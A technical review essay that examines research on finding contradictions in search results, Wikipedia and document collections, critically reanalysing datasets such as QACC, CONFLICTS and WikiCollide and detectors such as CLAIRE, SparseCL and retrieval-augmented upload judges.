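WikiContradict can't show how common conflicts are, because the researchers went looking for them. To build the QACC dataset, described in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) started instead with questions that AmbigQA labels as unambiguous and collected up to 10 Google results for each. Crowd workers read the short extracts that Google displays and listed the different answers they found. About 25% of the 1,510 questions had more than one answer, and 10% had at least three. The share with more than one answer was about 20% for questions beginning with "who" and almost 40% for those beginning with "how".

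Only 12 of the 41 workers who took the entrance exam passed it, but each question had only one labeller. One of the researchers rechecked 50 questions, and agreement with the workers on whether there was a conflict had a kappa of 0.615. If the researcher and the workers each saw conflicts in a quarter of the questions, chance agreement would be 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625, and a kappa of 0.615 would mean they agreed on about 43 of the 50. Seven disagreements is a lot for a sample with only about 12 conflicts, so the 25% is a rough estimate.

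The estimate also covers more than contradictions, because Liu and colleagues count a conflict whenever any two passages, each read alone, would lead a reader to different answers. They chose this definition because compatible passages can also confuse a model if they suggest different answers. People compared the answers, so they could ignore differences in spelling or wording, but nobody asked them whether both answers could be true.

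The workers' instructions include the question of when Croatia finished third in the football World Cup, with three different answers: "1998", "2022" and "1998 and 2022". The last is correct, and the other two are merely incomplete. The entrance exam includes the question of who played Spock's father in *Star Trek*. Some extracts name Mark Lenard, from the original series, and others name Ben Cross, from the 2009 film. Both are right, so even a question that sounds unambiguous can have two correct answers.

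Another example is a question about Venus's period of revolution in Earth years. A worker identified three possible answers and chose 0.615. The extracts also contain 224.7 days, which is the same period in different units, and 243 days, which is how long the planet takes to rotate once.

The share of questions with real contradictions is therefore probably well below 25%, although the short extracts may omit some conflicts that appear in the full pages. Most of the differences in QACC are between names, times and places, because the source questions have short answers. A detector based on entity matching could score well against these labels without being good at finding contradictions, because many of the harmless mismatches it would flag are also labelled as conflicts.

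Liu and colleagues tested how well models answered the questions, not whether they detected the conflicts. GPT-4o-mini gave exactly the expected answer to 42.5% of the questions with conflicts and 54.1% of those without. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 35.8% and 53.1%. Some of these gaps may arise because questions with several reported answers are harder anyway.

They also tried instructing the model to find and ignore altered passages, a method from research on planted conflicts. On questions with conflicts, this lowered GPT-4o-mini's score to 39.1% and Claude's to 31.4%. The instruction doesn't suit real search results, where a passage can be out of date or answer a slightly different question without anyone having altered it.

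The frequency of conflict depends heavily on which questions researchers choose. *Benchmarking LLM’s Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (2026) reports explicit contradictions for 57.2% of its 1,814 real questions, more than twice the share of QACC questions with differing answers. Both figures are shares of questions, not of passage pairs. If one of a question's 10 results disagrees with the other nine, only 9 of the 45 possible pairs (20%) conflict.

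### Search results labelled by type of conflict

Cattan and colleagues avoided some of the problems with short extracts by adding the most relevant 512 tokens of each page. Their dataset, CONFLICTS, has 458 queries with an average of 9.2 search results. Of these queries, 162 came from a set of controversial yes-or-no questions, 146 from a set whose answers depend on place or time, 95 from a set about fast-changing facts, and 55 from QACC.

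Two annotators with training in linguistics separately labelled each query, using the taxonomy that runs from "no conflict" to "misinformation". They then discussed their differences, and a third annotator reviewed the result. To reduce the amount of reading, the annotators also saw the answer that Gemini 1.5 Pro gave from each page alone. They were told to treat these answers as optional hints, but a wrong answer could have led both of them to the same mistake.

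Cattan and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed before their discussion. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial substitute, because it applies the same five types to a larger collection. Two reviewers per example agreed on the type for 83.5% of the training data (kappa 0.77), which includes queries from CONFLICTS. When reviewers screened candidates for a separate benchmark, they agreed 94.8% of the time (kappa 0.92). The reviewers belonged to the research group, so people who know the taxonomy less well might agree less often.

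Models were well below these levels. In 2025, they named the type correctly between 53.1% (Qwen 2.5 72B) and 65.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of the time. Always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35.2%. In October 2026, Khatri and colleagues got 70% from Gemini 3.8 Flash on 406 of the queries, after setting aside the other 52 for development. With about 400 queries, each score has a margin of error of four or five percentage points, so chance could explain part of the improvement. Only 4 of the 406 queries are labelled as misinformation, which is too few to measure how well models recognise it. Cattan and colleagues suggest that search engines keep most false pages out of the top results. An organisation's own files may not be filtered this way.

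Complementary answers and conflicting opinions seem to be the hardest types to tell apart, as Khatri and colleagues' results suggested. Mishra and colleagues' reviewers also had trouble with complementary answers. When they judged whether a response suited its type of conflict, they agreed least on those and on outdated information.

Cattan and colleagues examined 40 inappropriate answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but didn't publish a table of which conflict types models confuse. When sources held different opinions, the model often presented only one or clearly favoured one. When sources agreed, or some were just out of date, it often expressed doubt about a settled fact.

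### Does naming the type improve the answer?

The appropriate answer depends on the type of conflict, so Cattan and colleagues tested whether identifying the type first improves a model's answers. They compared an ordinary prompt with one that asks the model to predict the type before answering and one that states the correct type. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash answered appropriately with its reasoning mode on.

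| Type of conflict | Ordinary prompt | Model predicts type first | Correct type supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

Almost all the benefit of predicting the conflict type came from cases of conflicting opinions, where the score doubled. When the sources agreed, predicting the type made the answers slightly worse, perhaps because the model sometimes predicted a conflict that wasn't there.

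Across all the models, supplying the correct conflict type raised the share of appropriate answers by an average of 24 percentage points, and having the model predict the type raised it by 9. The improvement was mainly in how the answers presented the sources, because the facts in them hardly changed. For questions with one correct answer, Gemini included it 90.8% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 89.9% when given the type. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades matched people's on 89 of 100 examples. It checked for the style that suits each type, so supplying the type may also have raised the scores by hinting at the style being graded.

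Mishra and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. They trained four models to assess each document and name the type of conflict before answering. Supplying the correct type then raised their score for appropriate behaviour by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, presumably because the models had already learned most of what the label adds. For models without this training, the label lowered most scores, including the share of claims with proper support and citations, which fell by 0.238. Cattan and colleagues used different prompts and scoring, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other, but a correct label doesn't help every model.

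### Different patients, different years

Medical sources often differ because they describe different patients. In the CONFLICTS query about whether fasting helps people with diabetes, one search result summarises small studies of type 1 and type 2 diabetes. Another recommends fasting as a treatment for type 2, and a third advises against it for people with diabetes in general, as well as for children and pregnant women. The annotators labelled this a conflict of opinions or research. A detector that compared only "effective" with "not recommended" might assign the same label without identifying the difference in patient groups.

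Differences of scope are common in other subjects too. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) sorts 402 conflicts between sources by cause. Differences in scope or definition account for 175, differences in measurement method for 103, and changes over time or unclear event dates for 30. Only 94 (23%) are direct disagreements about what happened or what is true. A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, assigned the causes, so these shares are less certain than they would be if people had labelled the conflicts.

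Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, studied medical retrieval on a larger scale, but without human labels for the contradictions. They asked the same six questions about each of 1,476 medicines, such as how to use it and whether it has side effects. For each question, they searched the medical research database PubMed for abstracts published between 1975 and 2025 and kept up to 20 abstracts, chosen to span many years. They took the correct answers from official Australian patient leaflets.

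To score a pair of abstracts, their software found sentence pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 and ran a medical NLI model on each one. The highest contradiction score became the score for the two abstracts. Each abstract's own score was the average of its scores against all the others retrieved for the same question.

By this measure, 56% of the abstracts had an average contradiction score of 0.6 or more, and 29% had 0.8 or more. So many abstracts are unlikely to contradict most of the others on the same question. Because the score for two abstracts is the maximum over many sentence pairs, one wrong score can mark them as contradictory. The NLI model was also given the sentences without the rest of the abstract, which may be the only place that states the patients' age, the dose or the condition treated. If one trial finds that a drug works in adults and another that it doesn't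 work in children, the two key sentences can look contradictory although both findings are correct. Javadi and colleagues didn't record the patient groups, so their data can't show how many high scores have this cause.

Dates are another possible cause. High scores became more common after 2000 and made up about half or more of the total from 2010 on. The researchers attribute this to the growth of medical research and to newer findings that overturned older ones. If later abstracts are longer, the scoring method could also explain some of the rise, because longer texts produce more sentence pairs.

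The effect on answers is also smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Javadi and colleagues gave five models, including Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 20B, three selections of five abstracts. They scored the answers with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the leaflet.

| Abstracts supplied | Average ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| Highest-ranked by similarity, variety and date | 0.131 |
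| Least contradictory | 0.118 |
| Most contradictory | 0.114 |

The paper reports an 18.2% drop from the first selection to the most contradictory one, but its scores for the five models give a drop of about 13%. About three quarters of that drop also appears with the least contradictory abstracts, so most of it probably comes from giving the models text that is less relevant. Scores differ by only about 4% between the least and most contradictory abstracts.

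## Finding the conflicting pair in long texts and large collections

WikiContradict and most other tests of contradiction detection supply the two conflicting texts, or a small set that includes them. In long documents and large collections, software first has to find the claims worth comparing. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) measured how much harder this makes the task. They gave models two full texts about the same event or topic and asked for all pairs of sentences that conflict, all pairs that overlap (make compatible claims about the same point) and all sentences with no counterpart in the other text.

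Their collection has 22,558 text pairs: 10,140 pairs of peer reviews of the same paper, 6,753 pairs of factual news articles and 5,665 pairs of political ones. The texts average about 33 sentences, so two of them form about 1,089 sentence pairs (33 × 33). On average, only 2.17 of these sentence pairs (0.2%) conflict and about eight overlap. The share that conflicts is probably higher than in an ordinary sample, because the researchers chose reviews with different recommendations and dropped text pairs in which they found no conflict.

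### Judging, pairing and extracting

Hossain and Karmaker tested models on three versions of the task to see where the models fail. In the first, the model judges whether two given sentences conflict. In the second, called pair alignment, it receives all the sentences involved in conflicts and has to match them up. In the third, it receives only the two full texts. The table shows F1 scores for conflicts.

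| Model | Judge a given pair | Match given sentences | Extract from full texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3% | 74.9% | 48.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 86.5% | 79.4% | 30.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 75.1% | 46.5% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8% | 59.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 58.9% | 45.3% | 1.2% |

The columns aren't quite comparable, because guessing would score around 50% on a balanced yes-or-no question but close to zero when the model has to pick two sentences out of 66. Matching can also be trivial, since two texts with a single conflict have only one possible pairing. That may be why Llama-3.2-3B scored higher on matching than on judging.

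Comparing models within a column avoids this problem. Phi-4-14B judges given pairs about as well as Gemma-4-31B, but its extraction score is 18 points lower. A test on given pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well a model finds conflicts in full documents.

The hardest step also differs between overlaps and conflicts. For overlaps, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 89.8% to 67.8% when it had to match the sentences, and only a little further, to 61.1%, when it also had to find them. For conflicts, most of the drop came when it had to find the sentences in the full texts. There are usually few conflicts, hidden among many sentences that agree or have no counterpart. On average, about half of the conflicts Gemma-4-31B reported were wrong, and it missed nearly half of the real ones.

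Some errors have little to do with contradiction, because the model must copy each sentence and an inexact copy can fail to match the answer key. In a sample of 300 Gemma errors spread evenly over conflicts, overlaps and the two kinds of unmatched sentence, 22.7% were copying errors of this kind. Only 5.7% came from naming the wrong relation for a correctly identified pair. The study also covers only open models with up to 35 billion parameters, with their built-in reasoning switched off, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

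Similarity search only partly solves the problem. For each sentence, the researchers used a small embedding model to rank the sentences of the other text. The true counterpart came first for 63.5% of overlaps but only 37.0% of conflicts, and it was in the top five for 92.5% of overlaps and 80.0% of conflicts. Checking the top five for each of 33 sentences would reduce 1,089 comparisons to 165 and keep about 1.7 of the 2.17 conflicts. Only about 1% of the remaining pairs would conflict, so even a fairly good judge would raise several false alarms for each real conflict it finds.

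### Machine-made labels and fine-tuning

Language models produced the answer key. GPT-4.1-mini and Mistral Medium 3.5 each proposed overlaps and conflicts, then voted on every proposal along with Llama 3.3 70B. Because the two proposers held two of the three votes, a mistake they shared could win a majority.

Three annotators reviewed the automatic labels for 120 text pairs and agreed with 83.2% of the conflict labels, the lowest share for any relation. For another 100 pairs, one annotator searched the texts from scratch and found 182 conflicts. The automatic labels marked 177 conflicts, and the annotator had also found 168 of them, which gives a precision of 94.9% and a recall of 92.3%.

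The second result looks better, but those 100 text pairs seem to be easier than average. Gemma-4-31B's F1 for conflicts was 62.4% on them, compared with 48.6% on the full test set. It was 60.8% when Hossain and Karmaker scored the same answers against the annotator's labels, so errors in the machine-made labels probably explain little of the models' difficulty.

Fine-tuning on the task raised Qwen-3-8B's F1 for conflicts from 22.7% with its best prompt to 50.8%, slightly above the much larger Gemma. A quarter of the 16,916 training pairs was enough to reach 47.9%. The improvement was just as large against the annotator's labels, from 30.5% to 61.0%, which suggests that the model wasn't simply learning to imitate the models that made the training labels.

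The training works less well on unfamiliar kinds of text. Leaving peer reviews out of the training data lowered the score on peer reviews by 4.8 points, while leaving out either kind of news lowered the score on that kind by less than two points. Even with the full training data, the 8B model missed about half of the conflicts.

### An agent that searches Wikipedia

Software can read two texts in full, but with an encyclopaedia it has to select what to read. Semnani and colleagues built CLAIRE to take a single fact from Wikipedia and search the rest of Wikipedia for anything that contradicts it. Ordinary fact-checking software can stop at the first passage that supports a claim, but CLAIRE has to keep searching. For example, one article reports that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, while a table in another dates the title's creation 23 years earlier.

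CLAIRE is an agent, a language model that chooses its next action from what it has read so far. It can take up to ten steps, and at each one it has four options:

- **Search:** it writes a query and receives 15 passages from outside the fact's own article.
- **Explain:** a language model writes a short background note on an unfamiliar term, such as the tie-break rules in tennis.
- **Clarify:** the software retrieves ten passages about similarly named people, places or events, and a language model describes how they differ.
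- **Report:** the agent submits a contradiction for a person to review.

A separate prompt rewrites the fact with context from its article, compares it with the evidence and gives it an inconsistency score from 0 to 1.

In one example from the researchers' data, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gives Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article says he was born on 27 February 1902, so he turned 34 that year. Entity matching would find no second age to compare with 29. A search for Costa finds his birth date, and the model can use it to calculate his age.

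### How much of Wikipedia contradicts itself

Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random from a November 2024 copy of the English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and the researchers confirmed 23 of these by hand. The estimated rate is 23/700, or 3.3%, with a 99% margin of error of

2.576 × √(0.033 × 0.967 / 700) = 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points. They describe the estimate as a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions among the other 656 facts. If it found only half of them, the true rate would be about 6.6%.

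Scaled up to the whole encyclopaedia, the interval runs from 37.6 million to 121.9 million inconsistent facts. *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2025), a report in Wikipedia's own newsletter, uses a number near the middle of that range as a minimum. The total could be higher because CLAIRE may have missed some inconsistencies, but the sample alone is also compatible with 40 million.

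The 3.3% is a share of facts, not of comparisons, so it isn't the base rate for a detector that judges pairs. If software compares each fact with 20 retrieved passages, and each inconsistent fact conflicts with one of them, only about 0.17% of the comparisons (0.033/20) are real contradictions. About half of CLAIRE's flags were correct (23 of 44) because it flagged so few facts, including only 21 of the 677 with no confirmed contradiction.

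The team also checked two datasets that researchers use to score systems' answers. In AmbigQA, 4.0% of the examples had answers that conflicted with something else in Wikipedia. In FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported had such a conflict. A system that found the conflicting article could give a reasonable answer and still be scored as wrong.

### WikiCollide and its contradictions

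A random sample of 700 facts yields too few contradictions for testing detectors. For WikiCollide, Semnani and colleagues extracted 89,300 facts from articles that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important. A simple search followed by GPT-4o mini discarded facts that showed no sign of a contradiction, leaving 1,880. After annotators removed facts that didn't match their source paragraphs, 955 remained. People labelled 331 of these (34.7%) as inconsistent.

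| Type of inconsistency | Share |
|---|---|
| Numerical, differing by one unit | 23.0% |
| Numerical, larger difference | 31.7% |
| Logical | 17.5% |
| Different definitions | 10.6% |
| Temporal | 7.9% |
| Named entity | 6.0% |
| Categorical or spatial | 3.3% |

Numbers account for 54.7% of the contradictions, while only 6.0% come from texts naming different people, organisations or places. Software that compared only names would miss nearly all of the contradictions. Comparing numbers would catch more, but it would still miss cases like Costa's age, which the researchers class as numerical although the two articles state different quantities. Some of the cases with different definitions may not be strict contradictions, because both claims could be true.

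The researchers compared CLAIRE with two simpler systems that each retrieve 20 passages once. One puts all 20 in a single language model prompt, and the other assigns an NLI label to each passage separately. All three used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. These are their scores on the 478 test facts.

| System | AUROC | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE | 75.1% | 69.3% | 69.6% |
| All passages in one prompt | 73.0% | 69.0% | 69.7% |
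| NLI pipeline | 72.2% | 67.0% | 70.2% |

CLAIRE's AUROC of 75.1% means it ranks a consistent fact above an inconsistent one about a quarter of the time. Its lead over the simpler systems is small, and the NLI pipeline has the best F1. With 478 facts, each AUROC has a margin of error of four or five points, although testing all the systems on the same facts makes their differences somewhat more certain.

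The choice of model mattered more than the agent's design. On the validation half of the data, CLAIRE's AUROC fell from 80.9% with GPT-4o to 68.1% with o3-mini, although accuracy hardly changed. Nearly all of o3-mini's scores were close to 0 or 1, which left little basis for ranking the facts.

CLAIRE also helped to build the dataset that tests it. Annotators worked from a report containing the passages it had found, its clarifications and a machine-written argument for each verdict. If its search missed a contradiction, the annotators would probably have labelled the fact consistent. CLAIRE's low score for that fact would then count in its favour, while a rival system that found the missing passage would be penalised. But the initial filter removed the facts that were easiest to recognise as consistent, which probably lowers every system's performance compared with a random sample of facts.

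### Help for human editors

In preliminary studies, Semnani and colleagues found that people were generally good at judging inconsistencies but struggled to find the relevant pages. So they designed CLAIRE to help people, and tested it as a browser extension with eight experienced Wikipedia editors. Each editor spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with the extension and 30 minutes on another article with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots.

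With CLAIRE, the editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same time on average, and seven of the eight reported more confidence in finding them. This supports the idea that searching is what slows people down, but eight editors are too few to measure the benefit precisely. The researchers had also chosen articles they knew contained several inconsistencies. On ordinary articles, editors would spend a larger share of their time on false alarms, and one participant was "very annoyed every time it was wrong".

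### Where the false alarms come from

Shared names caused errors in all three systems, as they had in AuContraire in 2008. In one WikiCollide example, the article on the gunmaker John Browning gives 1859 as the birth year of Jonathan Browning, his half-brother. Another article gives 1805 as the birth year of the gunsmith Jonathan Browning, their father. CLAIRE has a clarification step for such cases, but it didn't prevent all the errors.

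**Rounding** produces different numbers for the same quantity. One article converts New York's five-cent subway fare of 1904 to $2 in 2023 money, and another to $1.70. The annotators didn't count this as a contradiction, because the first article may have rounded up. Software that ignored small differences would miss real contradictions, since 23% of those in WikiCollide differ by only one unit.

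Translation can give one work several titles, and CLAIRE sometimes mistakes these for contradictions, partly because of its prompt. In a worked example there, a song that appears as both "Song is Universal" and "Universal Song" gets a score of about 0.8, even though it is described as probably the same song. Yet the researchers count such variants as false alarms in their error analysis.

When splitting a paragraph separates a figure from its year, CLAIRE sometimes mistakenly compares it with a figure for another year.

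**Belief** is a problem when CLAIRE mistakes a reported opinion for a statement of fact, or an intention for an action.

One editor reported that CLAIRE also wrongly flagged a conflict when American buildings were listed as having Palladian influence but other articles called their style Georgian or Renaissance Revival. A building can have more than one influence, so these descriptions don't exclude each other.

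Mismatches have similar causes when software compares text with structured data. Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026) compared answers from tables with facts in a knowledge graph in *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*. Some mismatches were real conflicts, while others came from changes over time, missing graph structure or errors in turning questions into database queries.

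### Embeddings trained to find contradictions

CLAIRE still relies on ordinary similarity search to find the right passage. Contradiction retrieval instead changes the search itself and aims to rank passages that contradict the query first. A cross-encoder could score every passage in the collection, but Xu and colleagues found this at least 200 times slower than comparing stored vectors. Their method, SparseCL, keeps the usual embedding and adds a second one. They train the second so that the embeddings of a sentence and its contradiction differ strongly in a few positions, while those of a sentence and its paraphrase differ slightly in many.

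To measure this, they use Hoyer sparsity. If x is the difference between two vectors of length d, then

H(x) = (√d − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√d − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖x‖₂ is the ordinary length. With four positions, a difference of (1, 0, 0, 0) gives (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1, and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives (2 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 0. The final score is the cosine similarity plus α times the sparsity, where α is a weight chosen on validation data. The cosine keeps the search on topic, and the sparsity moves contradictions up the list.

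Xu and colleagues tested this on passages that GPT-4 had rewritten as paraphrases and contradictions. They measured NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right passages rank near the top of the first ten results. With one embedding model, adding sparsity raised the score from 0.600 to 0.909 on passages from MS MARCO, a search dataset, and from 0.595 to 0.967 on passages from HotpotQA.

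Researchers also used SparseCL to clean collections to which they had added contradictions. On HotpotQA, this recovered about 78% of the search accuracy lost to the contradictions. But SparseCL can't tell which side of a contradiction is correct, so the researchers gave it one trustworthy version of each altered passage. An organisation with two conflicting policy documents often doesn't know which one to trust.

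### What the embeddings learned

Banerjee and Usbeck found that a system can do well on these tests without properly comparing the query with the passage. They replaced each query's learned representation with the average over all queries, so only the cosine part depended on the query. SparseCL still kept 63% of its improvement over cosine on HotpotQA and 28% on MS MARCO. GPT-4's contradictions have a recognisable style, as do those written by crowd workers in NLI data. One GPT-4 contradiction describes ice hockey as a non-contact sport in which players on grass kick a soft leather ball.

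Their own test removes this shortcut. It uses the Wikipedia edits on which cosine similarity succeeded for only 1.2% of queries. Each sentence is the right answer to one query and the wrong answer to another, so a preference for certain passages can help with at most one query in each pair. SparseCL ranked the contradicting sentence above the agreeing one for 12.1% of queries. Its median sparsity values for the two were almost identical, at 0.209 and 0.210. The query is a paraphrase that differs from both sentences in many words, so one changed fact has little effect on the overall pattern.

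MOLDCAST, which Banerjee and Usbeck present as an alternative, describes each passage by a set of slots. Each of the n slots holds a commitment a, between 0 and 1, for whether the passage addresses that slot, and a list of numbers v for its value. For a query q and a passage p, the clash is

K(q, p) = (1/n) Σ a_q a_p ‖v_q − v_p‖²

with the sum running over the slots. Two texts clash when both commit to a slot and hold different values. With one slot, full commitment and values of (1, 3) and (1, 5), the clash is 4, while a paraphrase that also has (1, 3) gives 0. The formula can be rewritten as a single inner product, so an ordinary vector index can search the whole collection with it. SparseCL has to fetch 1,000 passages by cosine first and then rerank them.

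MOLDCAST put the contradiction first for 39.9% of queries, more than three times SparseCL's share but less than the 50% expected from a coin toss. The practical benefit may be smaller than these percentages suggest. Cosine alone scored an NDCG@10 of 0.535, not far below the 0.631 it would get if the contradiction always came second, and a judge that reads the top five results would see the contradiction whether it came first or second.

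The trained slots also don't work as intended. All 16 commit on every passage and behave almost identically, so the model has no real way to mark a topic as unmentioned. They mostly record which numbers a sentence contains. The researchers inserted the numbers 1 to 100 into five sentence templates and found that the same number in two different templates produced only about 5% as much clash as two different numbers. The size of the difference had no effect, so 6 clashed with 7 as much as with 90.

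MOLDCAST has in effect learned a form of number matching that still works when the text is paraphrased, which suits a test where most edits change a number. In other collections, it would probably rank rounded figures and figures for different quantities as high as real contradictions, so a judge still has to check the results.

*MRMR* (2025) tests searches that combine text and images. Some of its tasks involve finding the rule that a vehicle design or a driver's behaviour breaks. Matching numbers would be little use for these tasks, because the case and the rule may have no number in common.

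### Searching with an invented contradiction

Sami and colleagues searched for contradictions without training a new embedding. Their local-government collection has 1,755 clauses, which form about 1.5 million pairs. For each clause, a language model writes a statement that would contradict it. For example, a ban on scheduling leave in an employee's last two weeks becomes permission to do so. The software retrieves the 50 clauses most similar to the original, reranks them by the average of their similarity to the original and to the invented contradiction, and keeps the top 25. This raised the share of planted contradictions with a correct clause in the top 20 from 81% to 88%.

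Adding context helped more in their other collection, a university's regulations. A clause such as "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could be about leave, overtime or purchasing, so a language model wrote one sentence explaining what each clause does and whom it covers, and the software embedded that sentence together with the clause. The share found in the top 20 rose from 74% to 98%, compared with a rise of only one point on the local-government policies.

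The search left about 31,000 pairs of local-government clauses. GPT-5 mini reduced these to 490, which included 92 of the 100 planted contradictions. With GPT-5.1 as the final judge, the system missed 24 contradictions, including 8 that never reached the judge and 16 that it wrongly rejected. In the university collection, all 50 planted contradictions reached the judge, which rejected 7. In most of these rejections, GPT-5.1 treated the two clauses as applying to different situations.

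Here, the system missed more contradictions when judging candidate pairs than when searching for them, the reverse of Hossain and Karmaker's result. One reason is that the system checks candidates one pair at a time instead of asking a model to extract everything from full texts. Another is that Sami and colleagues wrote each planted clause to contradict a particular existing one, so the two clauses deal with the same rule even when they use different words.

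The system found contradictions in the university's original regulations that nobody had planted, and these show what a real search may face. Two policies tell people to report discrimination on a form, but one specifies the "Equal Opportunity Report Form" and the other the "Equal Opportunity Compliance Inquiry Form". The rules are otherwise compatible, so software would have to identify these as two different forms rather than two names for the same one.

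## Trials inside retrieval systems with noisy documents

Tests on ready-made pairs of passages don't measure how much a detector helps a working system. In a working system, software cuts up the documents, a search selects which chunks get compared, and the answering model may ignore a false passage even without a detector. Zahweh and colleagues measured each of these stages in their PDF system. Both judges in that system run on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, so a current model might well score higher.

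### Two judges in one system

The upload judge checks each new chunk before it enters the collection, and the retrieval judge warns of conflicts among the top five chunks retrieved for a question. When the upload judge reports a conflict, a person can keep either chunk, keep both or write a replacement. If both stay, the software tags them so that later answers can include a warning without calling the judge again.

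| Test set | Upload judge: precision | Upload judge: recall | Retrieval judge: precision | Retrieval judge: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK sentence pairs | 95.5% | 94.4% | 82.9% | 99.3% |
| FEVER sentence pairs | 79.4% | 83.1% | 79.3% | 81.1% |
| FEVER passages of six claims | 81.9% | 84.3% | 80.4% | 52.0% |
| WikiContradict | – | 67.4% | – | 61.1% |
| PDF chunks at upload | 95.1% | 78.7% | – | – |
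| PDF chunks in the top five | – | – | 69.2% | 65.3% |

The upload judge has an F1 of 95.0% on SICK, a set of short, simple sentence pairs, but only 81.2% on FEVER. Many of its false alarms come from pairs that share a topic but make no comparable claim. On FEVER, it flagged 11.3% of the pairs in which the evidence supports the claim and 30.7% of the neutral pairs, in which the evidence doesn't settle the claim. On SICK, 19 of its 20 false alarms were neutral pairs. Neutral pairs make up only a seventh of each test set but are probably much more common among search results, which would lower precision there.

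Zahweh and colleagues tested how passage length affects the two judges by comparing Wikipedia introductions with passages of one to six claims. The upload judge found contradictions about as often in six-claim passages as in one-claim passages, but it flagged more harmless passages, 56 of 300 with six claims compared with 22 of 300 with one. The retrieval judge's recall fell to 52.0% on longer passages, so the team recommends using the upload judge's prompt at both stages.

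Contradictions between independently written passages were even harder to detect. On WikiContradict, the upload judge found 75.2% of the explicit contradictions and 53.6% of those that require inference. The similarity filter would also have removed some pairs before they reached the judge, so the whole upload check would catch only 59.5%.

The judge did better on the PDF chunks, with an F1 of 86.1%, but those conflicts came from entity substitution. The documents were also collections of unrelated passages, so few harmless chunks covered the same topic as a conflicting one. Even so, the judge missed about a fifth of the conflicting pairs, usually by treating the one changed name or number as immaterial. The reviewer had a reasonable workload of 173 cases for 860 chunks, and only 7 of those cases were false alarms.

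### What the upload check did for answers

The team measured the effect on answers by running 500 questions against three versions of the collection: the original documents alone, the originals plus all the altered copies, and the collection after the upload check. A simulated reviewer restored the original in every true conflict and kept both chunks after every false alarm. The table covers the 200 questions about altered passages, with chunks in the order the embedding search returned them.

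| Collection | Altered chunk in the top five | Correct answers | Answers with the altered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0% | 66.5% | 0% |
| All uploads admitted | 85.0% | 61.0% | 3.5% |
| After the upload check | 18.0% | 63.5% | 0.5% |

The fall from 85% to 18% is about what we would expect from the judge's recall. If the judge misses 21.3% of conflicting pairs, roughly 0.213 × 85% = 18.1% of the questions should still receive an altered chunk.

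The gain in accuracy is much smaller, at 2.5 points. That is five questions out of 200, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.33). When a cross-encoder reranked the chunks first, accuracy rose by 5.5 points, from 51.0% to 56.5%, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.051). A real reviewer would make mistakes, so these gains are upper limits for this test.

One reason is that the altered passages did little harm to begin with. The answering model rarely repeated the false value, probably because a random replacement name is often implausible. Instead, it declined to answer more often. With the cross-encoder, it declined 32.0% of the affected questions without the altered documents and 42.5% with them. A believable error, such as last year's price, might do more damage, but this test contains few such errors.

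The choice of reranker mattered more than the check. With all uploads admitted, the system answered 54.0% of the 500 questions correctly when the cross-encoder ordered the 20 candidates and 65.6% when a language model did. The two rerankers had tied on a standard search benchmark, but here the language model put a chunk with the answer in the top five for 96.0% of questions, compared with 76.8% for the cross-encoder. Better ranking also brings in more contradictions, because the altered chunks are just as relevant. Altered chunks reached the top five for 92.0% of affected questions with the language model and 69.5% with the cross-encoder.

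The retrieval judge raised a warning for 108 of the 134 affected questions whose top five contained both versions (80.6%), and for 11 of the 76 questions with no conflicting pair (14.5%). If one question in ten had a real conflict in its retrieved passages, only about 38% of warnings would appear on those questions at these rates. The team did not test whether the warnings helped users.

### A classifier backed by a language model

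The small classifier in ConflictRAG, the system that Wang and colleagues built, was right on 89.2% of pairs by itself, at no API cost. Sending the doubtful 27% to GPT-4o-mini added only 1.6 points, for a total of 90.8%, compared with 95.1% for GPT-4o-mini on every pair. Suppose the system had picked that 27% at random. The expected accuracy would be

0.73 × 89.2% + 0.27 × 95.1% = 90.8%

which is exactly what the cascade scored. Either the classifier's confidence says little about where it is wrong, or the pairs it finds difficult are also difficult for GPT-4o-mini. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 would send more pairs to the language model, but the highest accuracy at any threshold they tried was 91.3%.

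The test data are also easier than most search results. GPT-4o inserted the conflicts into questions from Natural Questions, and a manual check of 100 questions found that 91% of the insertions had worked. The cascade's precision of 92.1%, recall of 85.6% and accuracy of 90.8% imply that about 42% of the pairs conflict and that it wrongly flags about 5% of the pairs that don't. If one pair in ten conflicted, the same error rates would give a precision of about 64%.

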